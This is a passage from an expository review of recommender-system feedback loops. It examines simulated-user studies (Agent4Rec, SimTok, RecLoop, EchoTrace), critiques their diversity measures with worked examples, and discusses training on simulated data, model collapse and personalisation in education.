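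The researchers varied how often customers followed recommendations, from never to always. They measured the diversity of each customer's purchases with a Gini coefficient, which is lower when purchases are spread more evenly. The coefficient was 11% to 35% lower when customers always followed recommendations than when they never did, depending on the recommender. It hardly changed for customers who bought little, perhaps because the recommenders had too little information about them.

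Aggregate diversity fell with most recommenders. It fell most, by 28%, with LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories and raised the average overlap between customers by 110%. With NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate recommender tested, overlap fell by 33% and aggregate diversity ended up about the same as without recommendations. The paradox therefore depends on the recommender, and in this simulation a recommender could be more accurate without increasing concentration.

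The evidence that individuals' purchases became more varied is weaker than it sounds, because the individual Gini coefficient counts only categories that the person has bought. Suppose a shopper buys coffee six times and items from four other categories once each, then later buys only coffee and vitamins, five times each. The coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0, which would be read as more variety, although the shopper now buys from two categories instead of five.

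| | Coffee and four other products | Coffee and vitamins |
|---|---|---|
| Number of products | 5 | 2 |
| Entropy | 1.77 bits | 1 bit |
| Individual Gini coefficient | 0.4 | 0 |

The shopper's purchases are now perfectly diverse by the Gini coefficient, although they cover fewer products and have lower entropy. A recommender that sends everyone to the same few popular categories could improve this score by spreading purchases evenly among them. Barlacchi and colleagues themselves note that the apparent rise in diversity came mainly from repeated purchases of a few popular items.

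Their 2026 follow-up argues that the paradox largely comes from comparing, at the end of a simulation, people who follow recommendations more with people who follow them less. Suppose frequent followers start with a Gini coefficient of 0.3 and end at 0.4, while others go from 0.4 to 0.5. Frequent followers end with more varied consumption than the others, but both groups have become less varied. As described earlier, consumption in the simulations also became less varied over time.

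The measure may also have contributed to that fall. If the shopper who buys coffee six times in ten has bought only one packet of coffee and one loaf of bread, the Gini coefficient is 0. After ten purchases it is 0.4, although the shopper's habits have not changed. The simulations began with several months of real purchases, which would reduce this effect but might not remove it. Calculating the coefficient separately for each month, using the same number of purchases each time, would avoid the problem.

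The results for groups depended on the kind of service. Among Amazon customers, moving from no use of recommendations to full use raised the aggregate Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95 with the SpectralCF recommender. The average overlap between customers more than doubled with that recommender and two others. Among Last.fm listeners, aggregate diversity changed much less, and overlap rose by at most about 15%. The Last.fm data had a larger catalogue, with 9,254 artists for only 366 users, so listeners had fewer artists in common to begin with.

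In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time, which suggests it was approaching a limit. These simulations left out factors that might change the result. The 2025 version, for example, did not model price sensitivity, brand loyalty or the desire for novelty. Its designers also say it needs checking against long-term data from real customers.

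## Narrowing studied with simulated users

Barlacchi and colleagues simulated customers who chose products by formula. Other researchers have run closed-loop simulations with language-model agents and tracked how varied the recommender's lists were from round to round.

### Agent4Rec: four rounds of films

Zhang and colleagues divided the MovieLens films into four equal parts, one for each round. In each round, matrix factorisation recommended up to five pages of films, Agent4Rec's agents watched the ones they chose, and the recommender retrained before the next round. Over the four rounds, the average number of genres recommended to each agent fell, and each agent's most common genre made up a larger share of its recommendations on average.

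This is narrowing, but its cause is unclear. The recommender gained more data about each agent in every round, so its lists would have become more specific even if it was only correcting a vague first estimate. The agents' bias towards well-known films may also have pulled the recommender towards the genres with the most such films.

Visit length may matter too. An agent that leaves after two pages has seen eight films instead of 20, and eight films usually cover fewer genres. If the measures counted only the pages that agents reached, earlier exits in later rounds would look like narrowing. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a comparison run, such as one without retraining, that would separate these explanations.

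The study also used the simulated data to look for causes of film ratings. Popular films received more exposure and therefore more views. A retrained recommender would then show them even more, reducing aggregate diversity.

### SimTok: twenty agents on a video app

*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a short-video app with more than 4,000 real videos. Each video has a category at three levels, such as sport, football and Manchester United, with 21 categories at the broadest level and 232 at the finest. The agents read a video's title, tag and categories and its creator's popularity, then watch, like, comment on, save, skip or dislike it. Twenty agents each received five videos per round from a matrix factorisation recommender that learned from their reactions.

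The agents had invented profiles that gave their age, gender, type of city and the price of their phone. In one version, each profile also included a reason for using the app, such as entertainment or escapism. In the other, it included random scores on the Big Five personality traits. The entropy of the agents' videos fell sharply in both versions. It partly recovered after the first few rounds when the agents had reasons, but stayed low when they had personality scores. The recommender was the same in both versions, so the difference came from the profiles or from chance.

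Chance could have a large effect on the results of a simulation this small. Five videos from five different categories have an entropy of 2.32 bits, but if two of them share a category, the entropy falls to 1.92 bits. A few videos can therefore noticeably change an average over 20 agents.

Sukiennik and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the videos varied. The first was to change how many first-round videos matched the agent's stated interests, which was half by default. Matching none or a quarter of them led to more variety with high satisfaction, measured as the share of videos that got a positive reaction. The researchers suggest that a loose match leaves room for lucky discoveries. That would imply less variety when all the videos matched, but this setting produced the most variety by the end, with somewhat lower satisfaction. Since both extremes produced more variety than the middle,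 the differences may be noise.

The other intervention changed how much each reaction counted in retraining:

| Weights | Watch | Like | Comment | Save | Skip | Dislike | Variety | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Lower than with progressive weights | Lower than with progressive weights |
| Simple | 1 | – | – | – | 0 | – | Moderate | Very low in most rounds |
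| Progressive | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −2 | Much higher | High |
| Reversed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Lowest | Highest |

Progressive weights look like the best compromise, and a real service could test them cheaply. With reversed weights (bottom row), the agents were most satisfied when their videos were least varied, which complicates another of the paper's conclusions, that satisfaction rises with variety because agents get bored.

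### Why a median cannot count bubbles

SimTok also reports what share of agents are "in" a filter bubble. An agent is in the bubble if it encountered fewer categories than the median agent did in the same period. This rule compares agents with one another, so it cannot measure how common narrowing is. Here are three invented groups of five users:

| Categories each user saw | Median | Share "in" the bubble |
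|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 5 | 40% |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0% |

Between the top row and the middle one, every user loses two categories, but the share of users counted as being in a bubble stays the same. In the bottom row, everyone sees a single category and nobody counts as being in a bubble. The share cannot exceed 50%, because no more than half of a group can be below its median.

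In the version where agents had reasons for using the app, the share of them "in" the bubble rose slowly over the run, although variety fell and then recovered. The rule can identify which agents have less variety than their peers, but the researchers would need a fixed threshold or a comparison with each agent's own first rounds to measure how many have narrowed.

### RecLoop: recommenders that write item codes

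The largest of these simulations is RecLoop, which *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* introduced in 2026. It compares two kinds of recommender, both of which read a person's history in order. SASRec and Mamba4Rec are conventional sequential recommenders, which then score every product in the catalogue and show the ones with the highest scores. TIGER and OneRec are generative recommenders, which instead write out a product's code one part at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence.

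An item code is a short series of numbers that locates a product in the catalogue, from broad to fine. Suppose a single number, 7.3, summarises a product's description (real systems use a long vector). The options in the first layer are 0, 4 and 8. The nearest is 8, which leaves a remainder of −0.7. The options in the second layer are −1, 0 and 1. The nearest to −0.7 is −1, which leaves 0.3 for the third layer. A product at 7.1 would get the same first two numbers, so similar products share the beginning of their codes. RecLoop's codes have three layers, with 256 options in each.

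This could increase or reduce narrowing. Once a generative recommender has written the first code, it can only recommend products from that region of the catalogue. If feedback makes it favour a few first codes, users stop seeing products from whole regions. But it may still recommend many different products within a region.

RecLoop's agents ran on the language model Qwen3-8B, with profiles based on real people's Amazon reviews. The simulation used 4,905 agents for a catalogue of 2,420 office products and 19,412 agents for 11,924 toys. In each of 15 rounds, every agent saw five products and picked one, and the recommender was retrained on the picks. The agents kept their last five rounds in short-term memory and revised their profiles every five rounds.

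The variety of categories in each agent's list fell in most cases, with the steepest early drops under the two sequential recommenders. The main exception was OneRec on toys, where variety at the finer category level stayed about 50% above its first-round value. The table shows how much agents' lists overlapped, measured by the Jaccard index, and how unevenly exposure was spread across the toys.

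| Recommender | Overlap after 15 rounds, office products | Overlap after 15 rounds, toys | Gini coefficient for toys, first round → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (sequential) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (sequential) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 → 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 → 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 → 0.916 |

Two lists of five products have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two. For office products, the generative recommenders gave agents clearly more distinct lists. For toys, TIGER's lists overlapped the least but OneRec's overlapped the most.

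The generative recommenders compare even less favourably on Gini coefficients. On toys, their coefficients rose less than those of the sequential recommenders, but they started so close to the maximum of 1 that they had little room to rise, and both ended higher. TIGER would get a coefficient of 0.97 if it spread all its exposure evenly over 3% of the catalogue, or about 360 toys. Two agents who each see five of those 360 toys will rarely see the same one, so overlap can be low even when exposure is highly concentrated. On office products, the final coefficients ranged from 0.966 for OneRec to 0.993 for SASRec, equivalent to an even spread over about 82 products and about 17 respectively.

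The generative recommenders therefore did better on individual diversity and, on office products, on homogenisation, but they did not protect aggregate diversity on toys. The comparison also cannot establish that the codes were responsible, because OneRec is built on a large language model, and the model's size made a difference in a separate test on toys. After 15 rounds, the 3-billion-parameter version still used 129, 241 and 233 of the 256 codes in each of the three layers, while the half-billion-parameter version used 63, 119 and 70. Size mattered less on office products.

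### Narrowing inside the codes

The researchers also measured the entropy of the codes in each agent's list. With TIGER on office products, it fell by 54% in the first layer, 40% in the second and 13% in the third. The ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of everything TIGER recommended in the first round and 87% in the last. An agent might still have received a fair variety of pens while paints and filing boxes disappeared. The entropy of OneRec's codes fell less, by 13% to 19% in each layer.

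Developers can make the codes from product descriptions or from buying patterns, and this choice also affects how much variety is lost. On office products, TIGER's finest layer lost more variety when the codes came from buying patterns, perhaps because such codes already place popular products close together before the loop begins. On toys, OneRec's finer layers lost more variety when the codes came from product descriptions, so neither method is safer in general.

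### When every round needs a purchase

RecLoop's procedure adds one pick to every agent's history in every round, although the published prompt is ambiguous because it requires exactly one item but also permits none. Suppose an agent that wants paint sees five staplers. If it must pick one, the recommender will register interest in staplers and probably offer more. A real shopper would buy nothing, or search for paint. Simulated users already have trouble losing interest, and a forced choice prevents them from declining items even when they do.

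The average user started with 10.9 recorded interactions with office products and 8.6 with toys, so after 15 rounds, about 60% of a typical history consisted of an agent's picks from the recommender's own lists. Few real services feed the results of their own recommendations back into their data this heavily.

The researchers ran each configuration once and did not calibrate the agents against real behaviour. They describe the results as controlled comparisons between recommenders and advise against reading them as estimates of how severe narrowing is in real life.

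### How easily could a user escape?

A narrow list may be exactly what someone wants. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, therefore ask whether a user who tries to see something different can do so. They run the same simulated people twice. In one run, the prompt instructs the agents to broaden their horizons and watch a few films that do not match their tastes. In the other, it instructs them to rely on the recommender and watch the top-ranked films first. The recommender retrains after each of eight rounds, and

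escape potential = average over rounds of (categories shown to exploring agents / categories shown to reliant agents)

If exploring agents see 12 categories on average and reliant agents see 10, the score for that round is 1.2. Feng and colleagues treat a lower score as a sign of a worse bubble, because exploring makes less difference.

With 200 agents on MovieLens, TiCoSeRec, an accurate sequential recommender, scored 1.24, and random recommendations scored 1.35. Across six recommenders, the more accurate ones generally scored lower. Feng and colleagues conclude that modelling people's preferences accurately conflicts with helping them escape narrowed content.

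However, random recommendations scored 1.35, which suggests a problem with the measure. A random recommender ignores what users do, so exploring and reliant agents should get equally varied lists, and the score should be about 1. The score is probably higher because the exploring agents saw more films. Their prompts also set their activity trait to the highest level and the reliant agents' to the lowest, and more active agents browse more pages in Agent4Rec, whose design Feng and colleagues follow. If the exploring agents did see more films, the measure partly reflects how many pages agents browsed, and comparing the same number of films in both runs would fix this.

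A ratio can also fall when both groups see more variety. Suppose a service adds random films, and exploring agents go from 12 categories to 14 while reliant agents go from 10 to 12. The score drops from 1.2 to 1.17. This may help explain the paper's most surprising result, that replacing up to 30% of a list with random items lowered the score, and that the score recovered only when about 70% of the list was random. The result does not show that a little randomness makes lists less varied. Conversely, a recommender could improve its score by showing reliant users fewer categories.

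The experiment is more informative about the agents. The variety of films shown rose over the rounds for exploring agents and fell for reliant ones with matrix factorisation, LightGCN and a third recommender. In one comparison, changing the agents' behaviour affected variety more than replacing LightGCN with TiCoSeRec did. A researcher could therefore make the same recommender widen or narrow the range of films shown by changing a few sentences in the prompt.

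### From simulated narrowing to real narrowing

To conclude from such a simulation that real people's exposure would narrow, one needs three premises:

1. The agents respond to repetition as people do.
2. The simulated recommender behaves like the ones real services use.
3. The result survives changes of prompt and language model.

None of these studies compared how agents and people react as a list becomes more repetitive. The usual checks test taste instead. Feng and colleagues gave their agents Agent4Rec's taste test, and the exploring and reliant versions both scored 68%. The test could not distinguish between the two versions even though they pushed recommenders in opposite directions, so passing it is weak evidence that a simulated loop is realistic.

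SimTok's agents became less satisfied as variety fell in the main runs, which resembles boredom, but there were no human figures to compare with theirs. Some designers instead write a rule for how users react to repetition. In the simulator used for *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), a user starts with up to 20 interactions per session and loses one whenever consecutive lists contain items from the same category. Such a rule makes the assumption visible, but a better basis would be an experiment that showed people and agents the same increasingly repetitive lists and measured how fast each group stopped clicking.

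Agent4Rec and SimTok used matrix factorisation, a standard recommendation method, but a large service typically combines several models, a search box and a stream of new items. RecLoop tested more recent designs, including a type already used in industry. It left out recommenders designed to keep lists varied, because it aimed to study ordinary ones trained for accuracy. Barlacchi and colleagues expect the retraining schedule to influence their results but have not yet tested it.

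One way to study narrowing is to send simulated users to a real service. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (*PersonaAct*, 2026) recorded two people watching 1,719 short videos, interviewed them, and trained an agent to imitate each person from the video frames and sound. They then gave the agents new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. After 800 videos, the number of categories in a window of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other.

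They also tested whether agents could escape a narrowed feed on Bilibili, Douyin (the Chinese TikTok) and Kuaishou. After 400 videos, each agent reversed its habits, watching briefly what it would have watched for a long time, and vice versa. The researchers compared the categories shown before and after using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is higher when the feed changes more. It ranged from 0.11 on Douyin to 0.34 on Bilibili. Some change would have occurred without the reversal, because two batches of 400 videos are never identical, and the study has no run in which the agent kept its original habits.

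This is strong evidence about the recommender but weaker evidence about the users. One of the two people watched for 7.8 seconds on average, and the agent's predictions were off by 5.1 seconds. The other watched for 21.9 seconds on average, and the predictions were off by 19.1 seconds, no better than those of an untrained model. A new account can also be expected to show some early narrowing, as on the news websites.

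**Prompts and models.** Most of the available evidence is against this premise. In SimTok, the kind of motivation in the profile affected whether variety recovered, and in the escape experiment, the prompt affected whether variety rose or fell. The problem is not specific to language models. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which the choice of rule for simulated behaviour significantly changed the predicted diversity. RecLoop used one language model, at a setting that removes randomness from its answers. Repeating it with other models would help, though the models might share a bias.

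The simulations so far show that a feedback loop can narrow exposure if users behave in certain ways, but not how often real users behave in those ways.

### Comparing recommenders under identical agents

RecLoop makes a more modest claim, which depends less on how realistic its simulated users are. If every recommender faces the same simulated users, a comparison between recommenders can be correct even when the amount of narrowing measured for each is wrong. The simulated users might be twice as repetitive as people, and the comparison could still correctly show which recommender narrows content most.

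The defence fails if the agents' errors affect one recommender more than another, which is likely in a loop. Leila's news app from the earlier example follows her clicks. A second app records her slight preference for science once and then always shows 80% science. The real Leila gets bored with science as it fills more of her feed, but the simulated Leila never does.

| | Simulated Leila, after 20 rounds | Real Leila, in the long run |
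|---|---|---|
| App that follows clicks | 97% science, 0.2 bits | 75% science, 0.81 bits |
| App with a fixed mix | 80% science, 0.72 bits | 80% science, 0.72 bits |

The simulation leads to the wrong choice of app because its users never get bored. Boredom would have corrected the app that follows clicks and made no difference to the other, so leaving it out makes only the more responsive app look worse. Using identical agents controls the comparison, but the agents must still behave realistically in any way that the recommenders respond to differently.

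### Separating the agents from the algorithm

In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021) argue that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and that deliberately simple users can reveal more. Their most useful simulated user picks at random from each list and reacts positively to everything. Since it has no preferences, any trend in what it is shown must come from the recommender.

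They used it to study whether recommenders push people towards popular items. In one test, a large production recommender with millions of items started from a single random item for each user. On average, that item was more popular than 50% of the catalogue. The next item was 33 points higher, and after 50 steps the average was 83%. Most of the increase came at the first step. After that, popularity fell slightly on average but kept rising for 41% of users, which a test of only the first recommendation would have missed.

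Yao and colleagues updated each user's history after every choice but did not retrain the model, so their experiment covers only part of the loop. The same idea would work in a closed-loop simulation. A researcher could run the loop three times from the same starting data and measure the variety of what the recommender shows. The figures here are invented:

| Who picks from the lists | Does the recommender retrain? | Fall in entropy |
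|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents | Yes | 0.9 bits |
| Random choice | Yes | 0.3 bits |
| Language-model agents | No | 0.1 bits |

Retraining on random picks produces a fall of 0.3 bits, which does not depend on the agents' tastes or habits. The other 0.6 bits of the full loop's fall depend on how the agents choose, so they are evidence about people only if the agents choose as people do. In the run without retraining, the agents' growing histories alone have little effect.

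Some of the 0.6-bit fall may be harmless, because a recommender that learns a real preference will show more of what the person likes. The researcher would repeat the full loop with other prompts and language models to find out how much of the fall depends on the design of the agents. If the fall ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 bits across these runs, the choice of agent would affect the result more than anything the experiment was meant to measure.

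Researchers can also apply this kind of control to a live service. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), four automated accounts first watch the videos that a real person watched. One account then continues to follow the person's path, while the others follow simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation or picking at random from the sidebar. Because the accounts share a history, comparing them separates what the recommender promotes from what the person chose. The method relies on a record of what the person did rather than a language model's prediction, so it can follow the person only until the record ends.

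*EchoTrace* (2026) suggests a way to vary the strength of the loop. It simulates recommenders that use language models, and a setting, α, controls where new training data comes from. At α = 1, every new interaction follows from the recommender's suggestions. At α = 0.5, half of them come from human behaviour instead. If narrowing grows steadily with α, the loop is probably responsible. If narrowing is just as strong when α is close to zero, the cause must be something else, such as people's own habits or the way the researchers measure variety.

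## Simulated users as a source of training data

A developer who uses simulated users only to test a recommender can discard the results if they turn out to be wrong. But if the simulated choices go into the training data, the recommender learns from them as if real people had made them. Suppose a simulation of a user named Ruth watches a second courtroom drama that the real Ruth would have turned down. The retrained recommender then shows the real Ruth more courtroom dramas. It may also show them to Tom, another user whose ratings are similar to hers.

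### Adding simulated choices to the log

The Agent4Rec study tried the simplest method. After a full run, it added the films each agent had watched to the record of the real person the agent stood for, as if that person had liked them, then retrained the recommender and tested it on films hidden from the real log. With matrix factorisation, Recall@20 rose from 0.1506 to 0.1570, so the top 20 contained 15.7% of a person's hidden films on average instead of 15.1%. The gains were smaller for LightGCN (0.1757 to 0.1765) and for a neural network called MultVAE (0.1609 to 0.1613).

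As a check, the designers instead added films that the agents had been offered but had not watched. LightGCN's recall fell to 0.1729, which suggests the agents' choices contained some real information. But matrix factorisation's recall still rose to 0.1523, so it kept about a quarter of its gain even with films the agents had rejected. All these films came from the recommender's own lists, which were already a reasonable guess at the person's taste.

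These gains in recall were measured on real people's ratings, though with the usual weaknesses of an offline test. The designers also report that the agents' satisfaction rose from 3.80 to 3.83 out of 10 with matrix factorisation, but this is weak evidence because the recommender had just learned from the same agents' choices.

### Training by trial and error

Reinforcement learning relies more on the simulator. The recommender picks an item, the simulator returns a reward, and the recommender adjusts its choices to earn more reward over a whole session. Shi and colleagues trained Taobao's search engine this way, using a simulator without a language model. *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a language model to the simulator used for this kind of training.

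Their language model runs before training, which reduces computation. It uses each item's description and reviews to list keywords for why someone might like or dislike the item. During training, three smaller models predict whether the user would like each recommended item. One counts the keywords that the item shares with the user's past likes and dislikes, another compares the keywords' meanings, and the third, SASRec, uses patterns in the user's history. The recommender receives a reward of 1 if at least two of them predict "like", and 0 otherwise.

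In the paper's example, a user of the review site Yelp had disliked a loud, crowded restaurant. The recommender suggested a pancake house that was also loud, and received no reward. It then suggested a bakery that shared no keywords with the user's history. This produced a tie in the keyword model, which breaks ties at random and happened to pick "like". SASRec agreed and the third model did not, so the recommender received its reward because of that random choice.

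Zhang and colleagues trained four recommenders on each of five datasets. On Yelp, 49% of the best recommender's top-ten recommendations were items the user "liked", compared with 35% for the worst. But the simulator determined which items counted as liked, so these figures measure how well each recommender learned to satisfy the simulator. The paper also treats higher rewards as a sign that its simulator is better than two others, although a simulator that labels too many items as liked would also produce higher rewards.

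The simulator's AUC of 0.674 is a more useful figure. Given one item a user liked and one the user disliked, the simulator scores the liked item higher about 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the better of the two alternatives scored 0.658. A recommender trained on such a simulator could exploit many errors, and the paper reports no test on real users. Trait interference would make this worse, because a recommender could earn rewards by showing poor matches to simulated users labelled as active.

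### Simulated buyers for new products

At least two systems that train on simulated choices have run on a live shopping platform. Both deal with new products, which have no clicks for a recommender to learn from. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Simulator for Cold-Start Recommendation*, describe ColdLLM, which works in three steps:

1. When a seller adds a product, a fast filter reduces billions of users to a few hundred who might want it.
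2. A language model, tuned on the platform's real clicks, reads the product description and each candidate's most relevant past choices. It answers whether that person would interact with the product, and the system keeps 20 people for whom the answer is yes.
3. The system calculates the product's vector as if those 20 people had clicked on it.

The simulated clicks change only the new product's vector, because Huang and colleagues did not want invented behaviour to alter the users' vectors. A wrong guess can therefore lead the system to show a product to the wrong people, but it doesn't directly change what the system has recorded about their tastes. It can do so indirectly if they click on the product.

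In a two-week A/B test, each version went to 5% of users. ColdLLM raised the sales value of new products by 16.9% compared with an existing method that estimates a product's vector from its description. Clicks rose by 7.25%. This is much stronger evidence than a simulator's own rewards, because real people made the purchases. But the figures cover only the first two hours after each product appeared, and they do not show whether total sales rose or people saw a wider range of products.

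*FilterLLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made the process faster by giving every user an entry in the language model's vocabulary. The model can then read a product description once and estimate how likely each user is to interact with the product, and the system draws its simulated clicks from those estimates. FilterLLM had processed more than a billion new items in two months on Alibaba's platform.

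Neither system simulates a user browsing, getting bored or leaving. There seems to be no public account of a live recommender that is repeatedly retrained on the choices of agents like Agent4Rec's, but companies seldom disclose their training data.

### How a small error can build up

This invented example shows what could happen if a service did retrain that way. Half of what people want to read is about one topic, so its true share is 50%. In every round, a fraction *a* of the new data comes from simulated users and the rest from real ones. The example assumes that:

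- real users choose the topic 50% of the time, whatever the recommender shows them
- simulated users choose it in proportion to its current share of the feed, plus 5 percentage points
- the service retrains on the latest round alone, and the topic's share of that data becomes its share of the next feed

This gives

next share = (1 − a) × 50 + a × (current share + 5)

The share stops changing when it reaches 50 + 5a / (1 − a).

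| Simulated share of new data (a) | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 80% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 68% | 90% | 95% |
| 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Each round keeps a fraction *a* of the previous error and adds a new error. When half the data is simulated, the old errors fade quickly and the total stays at 5 points, but when 90% is simulated, they fade slowly and add up to 45 points. Above about 91%, the topic eventually fills the whole feed.

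The outcome depends heavily on the assumption about how simulated users choose. If their tastes came from old records and they always chose the topic 55% of the time, the share could never exceed 55%, however much data they supplied. Agent4Rec's agents fall between these cases, because their tastes come from real ratings but they can choose only from what the recommender offers.

The assumption about real users may be too optimistic, because in an ordinary feedback loop people's choices partly follow what they are shown. Suppose the topic's share of real users' choices rises 5 points for every 10 points it gains in the feed. The long-run error then doubles, so the topic reaches 60% of the feed with half the data simulated and 90% with four-fifths simulated.

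### EchoTrace: feeding recommendations back

*EchoTrace* adds the recommender's own suggestions to people's histories as if they had accepted them, instead of using simulated users. The setting α is the share of new training data that comes from these suggestions, and any remaining entries come from what people actually chose.

The researchers used film ratings from 1,143 people on MovieLens, book reviews from 31,445 people on Amazon and business reviews from 9,102 people on Yelp. They divided the later part of each log into five periods and retrained the recommenders after each one. Each person received as many new entries per period as they had in real life. The three recommenders tested use language models in different ways. Cold-Item Aug adds simulated preferences for new items to the training data, LLMRec writes profiles of users and items, and A-LLMRec generates the recommendations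 directly.

In the first period, recommendations from Cold-Item Aug and LLMRec were more skewed towards popular items than people's actual choices on all three datasets. This skew had generally grown by the fifth period, when every new entry came from the recommender (α = 1). A-LLMRec did not have this skew at the start, possibly because 4% to 13% of its recommendations, depending on the dataset, were items that did not exist.

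Retraining did not correct the language models' mistakes about people either. LLMRec's guesses about MovieLens users' occupations were wrong more than 93% of the time in every period, and it labelled many users "film critics". Simulators such as SimUSER may make similar mistakes, because they infer a person's occupation from the same kind of ratings.

The researchers also report polarisation. They divided A-LLMRec's MovieLens users into two groups by the vectors that represent them, and the distance between the groups' centres grew from 3.73 to 9.29 over the five periods. LightGCN showed a much weaker trend or none. However, A-LLMRec's two groups had almost the same genre tastes and received similar mixes of popular and obscure films, so the growing distance does not show that they saw increasingly different content. The researchers also chose the groups by their separation in the last period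 and traced them backwards, which makes growth over time more likely to appear.

Real choices helped when they made up half of the new data (α = 0.5). A-LLMRec's recall on MovieLens rose by 23.74% between the first and last periods, but fell by up to 6.19% at α = 1. The biases and invented facts were generally weaker but did not disappear. Some of the improvement would be expected from any recent, accurate data. A run with only real choices would have shown how much the recommender's own suggestions still reduced accuracy.

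In A-LLMRec, the past item that most influenced a recommendation was one of the system's own earlier suggestions for 86% to 92% of users at α = 1, and for 45% to 65% at α = 0.5. The researchers interpret this as the system reinforcing itself. But halving α also halves the number of such suggestions in users' recent histories, so a system that simply gave more weight to recent items could produce a similar drop.

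### How much of the data users supply

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, argue that the long-run diversity of recommendations depends on how much of the data reflects users' own preferences. They worry about people letting an AI system choose for them, for example through autoplay or one-click purchases. Simulated users would affect the data in a similar way.

In one mathematical model, each round of training data combines users' own choices with choices drawn from the previous version of the recommender. The new version copies the proportions in that data. The expected concentration, measured as the chance that two randomly picked choices are the same, provably rises with every round.

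Unlike the simulated users in the earlier example, this recommender does not favour any topic, so no topic gains on average. Concentration still rises because small samples are uneven. If users like two topics equally, 100 choices might split 55 to 45. The recommender learns that split, and its own choices carry the imbalance into the next round.

The formula in the paper's appendix shows that the effect is limited. With two equally popular topics, perfect data would give a concentration of 0.5:

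| Users' own choices in each round | After first training | Long run, half the data from the recommender | Long run, 90% from the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.565 | 0.570 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.507 | 0.507 |

The number of real choices matters much more here than their share of the data. The share becomes important if the total amount of data is fixed, because more machine-made choices then mean fewer real ones. It would also matter more if the recommender's choices favoured one topic, as in the earlier example.

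The proof also uses the same sample of users' choices in every round, although the paper describes the choices as fresh. If the same calculation uses a new sample each round, with 100 choices from users and 100 from the recommender, concentration peaks at 0.505 after the first training and then falls to about 0.503. New choices from real users can therefore prevent the steady increase that the theorem describes.

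### Comparison with model collapse

A related problem, known as model collapse, occurs in models that generate text or images. As *Technohybridism* (2026) explains, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training such models indiscriminately on other models' output makes rare kinds of content disappear. If 1% of real choices involve a rare topic, for example, a sample of 100 choices has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, a model that copies the sample will never produce the topic, and neither will its successors if they train only on its output.

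Keeping the real data can prevent model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models collapsed when new synthetic data replaced the existing data in every round, but not when it was added to the original real data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to many standard statistical models. In these models, accumulating data limits the error to about 1.64 (π²/6) times that of a model trained on the real data alone.

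*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is less optimistic, concluding that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) explains that when synthetic data is added to real data rather than replacing it, error can stay within a limit even as the real share approaches zero. A model can therefore be worse than one trained only on real data without getting worse indefinitely. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that this accumulation prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse anyway.

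*Strong Model Collapse* is the closer comparison for simulated users, because its definition of synthetic data includes any data that differs systematically from real data. Chance errors tend to cancel as data accumulates, but a consistent bias does not. If the service in the earlier example starts with one round of real data, then adds only simulated data and keeps everything, the topic's share reaches 60% after ten rounds, compared with 100% if each round replaces the last. The share keeps rising, but so slowly that the topic would need more than 30,000 rounds to fill the feed.

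A steady supply of new real data works better. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a proof that keeping any fixed fraction of real data in each generation limits how far a model can drift. The model may still end up far from the truth. In the earlier example, 10% real data stops the drift only when the topic has reached 95%.

How a simulator picks its answers also affects the result. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) found that bias grows less when a model's outputs vary as much as samples from its training data. If readers would choose science 60% of the time, a simulator that always gives the most likely answer will record science every time. RecLoop's agents used this kind of setting, which makes an experiment easier to repeat but could be harmful in training data.

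Several services might also train on output from the same few language models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that generative models become more alike when they train on one another's output. The paper does not study recommenders, but shared bias among simulators could similarly lead separate services to make the same mistakes about what people want.

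Real data is also a less reliable anchor for a recommender than for a model trained on a fixed collection of human writing, because the recommender influences the clicks it collects. Clicks on randomly chosen items, like those in Leila's news feed, are a more reliable anchor.

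## Personalisation and the range of content learners see

Real clicks can correct a recommender's estimate of what people like, but a school also has to consider what its pupils should learn. A film service succeeds if viewers enjoy the films it recommends, whereas a child can enjoy a reading app every day and still miss something they will need next year.

### Liking, readiness and need

There are three different reasons to show an item to a learner:

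- Liking: the learner would choose it or enjoy it.
- Readiness: the learner knows enough to learn from it, with the help available.
- Need: the learner ought to meet it, because later topics depend on it or because the school, the family or the learner considers it part of a good education.

A recommender can estimate what learners like from their choices, and what they are ready for from their right and wrong answers. Neither is enough to determine what they need to learn, which depends on a judgement about the purpose of education. A log might show that pupils who are weak at fractions later struggle with algebra, but not whether every child should read some history.

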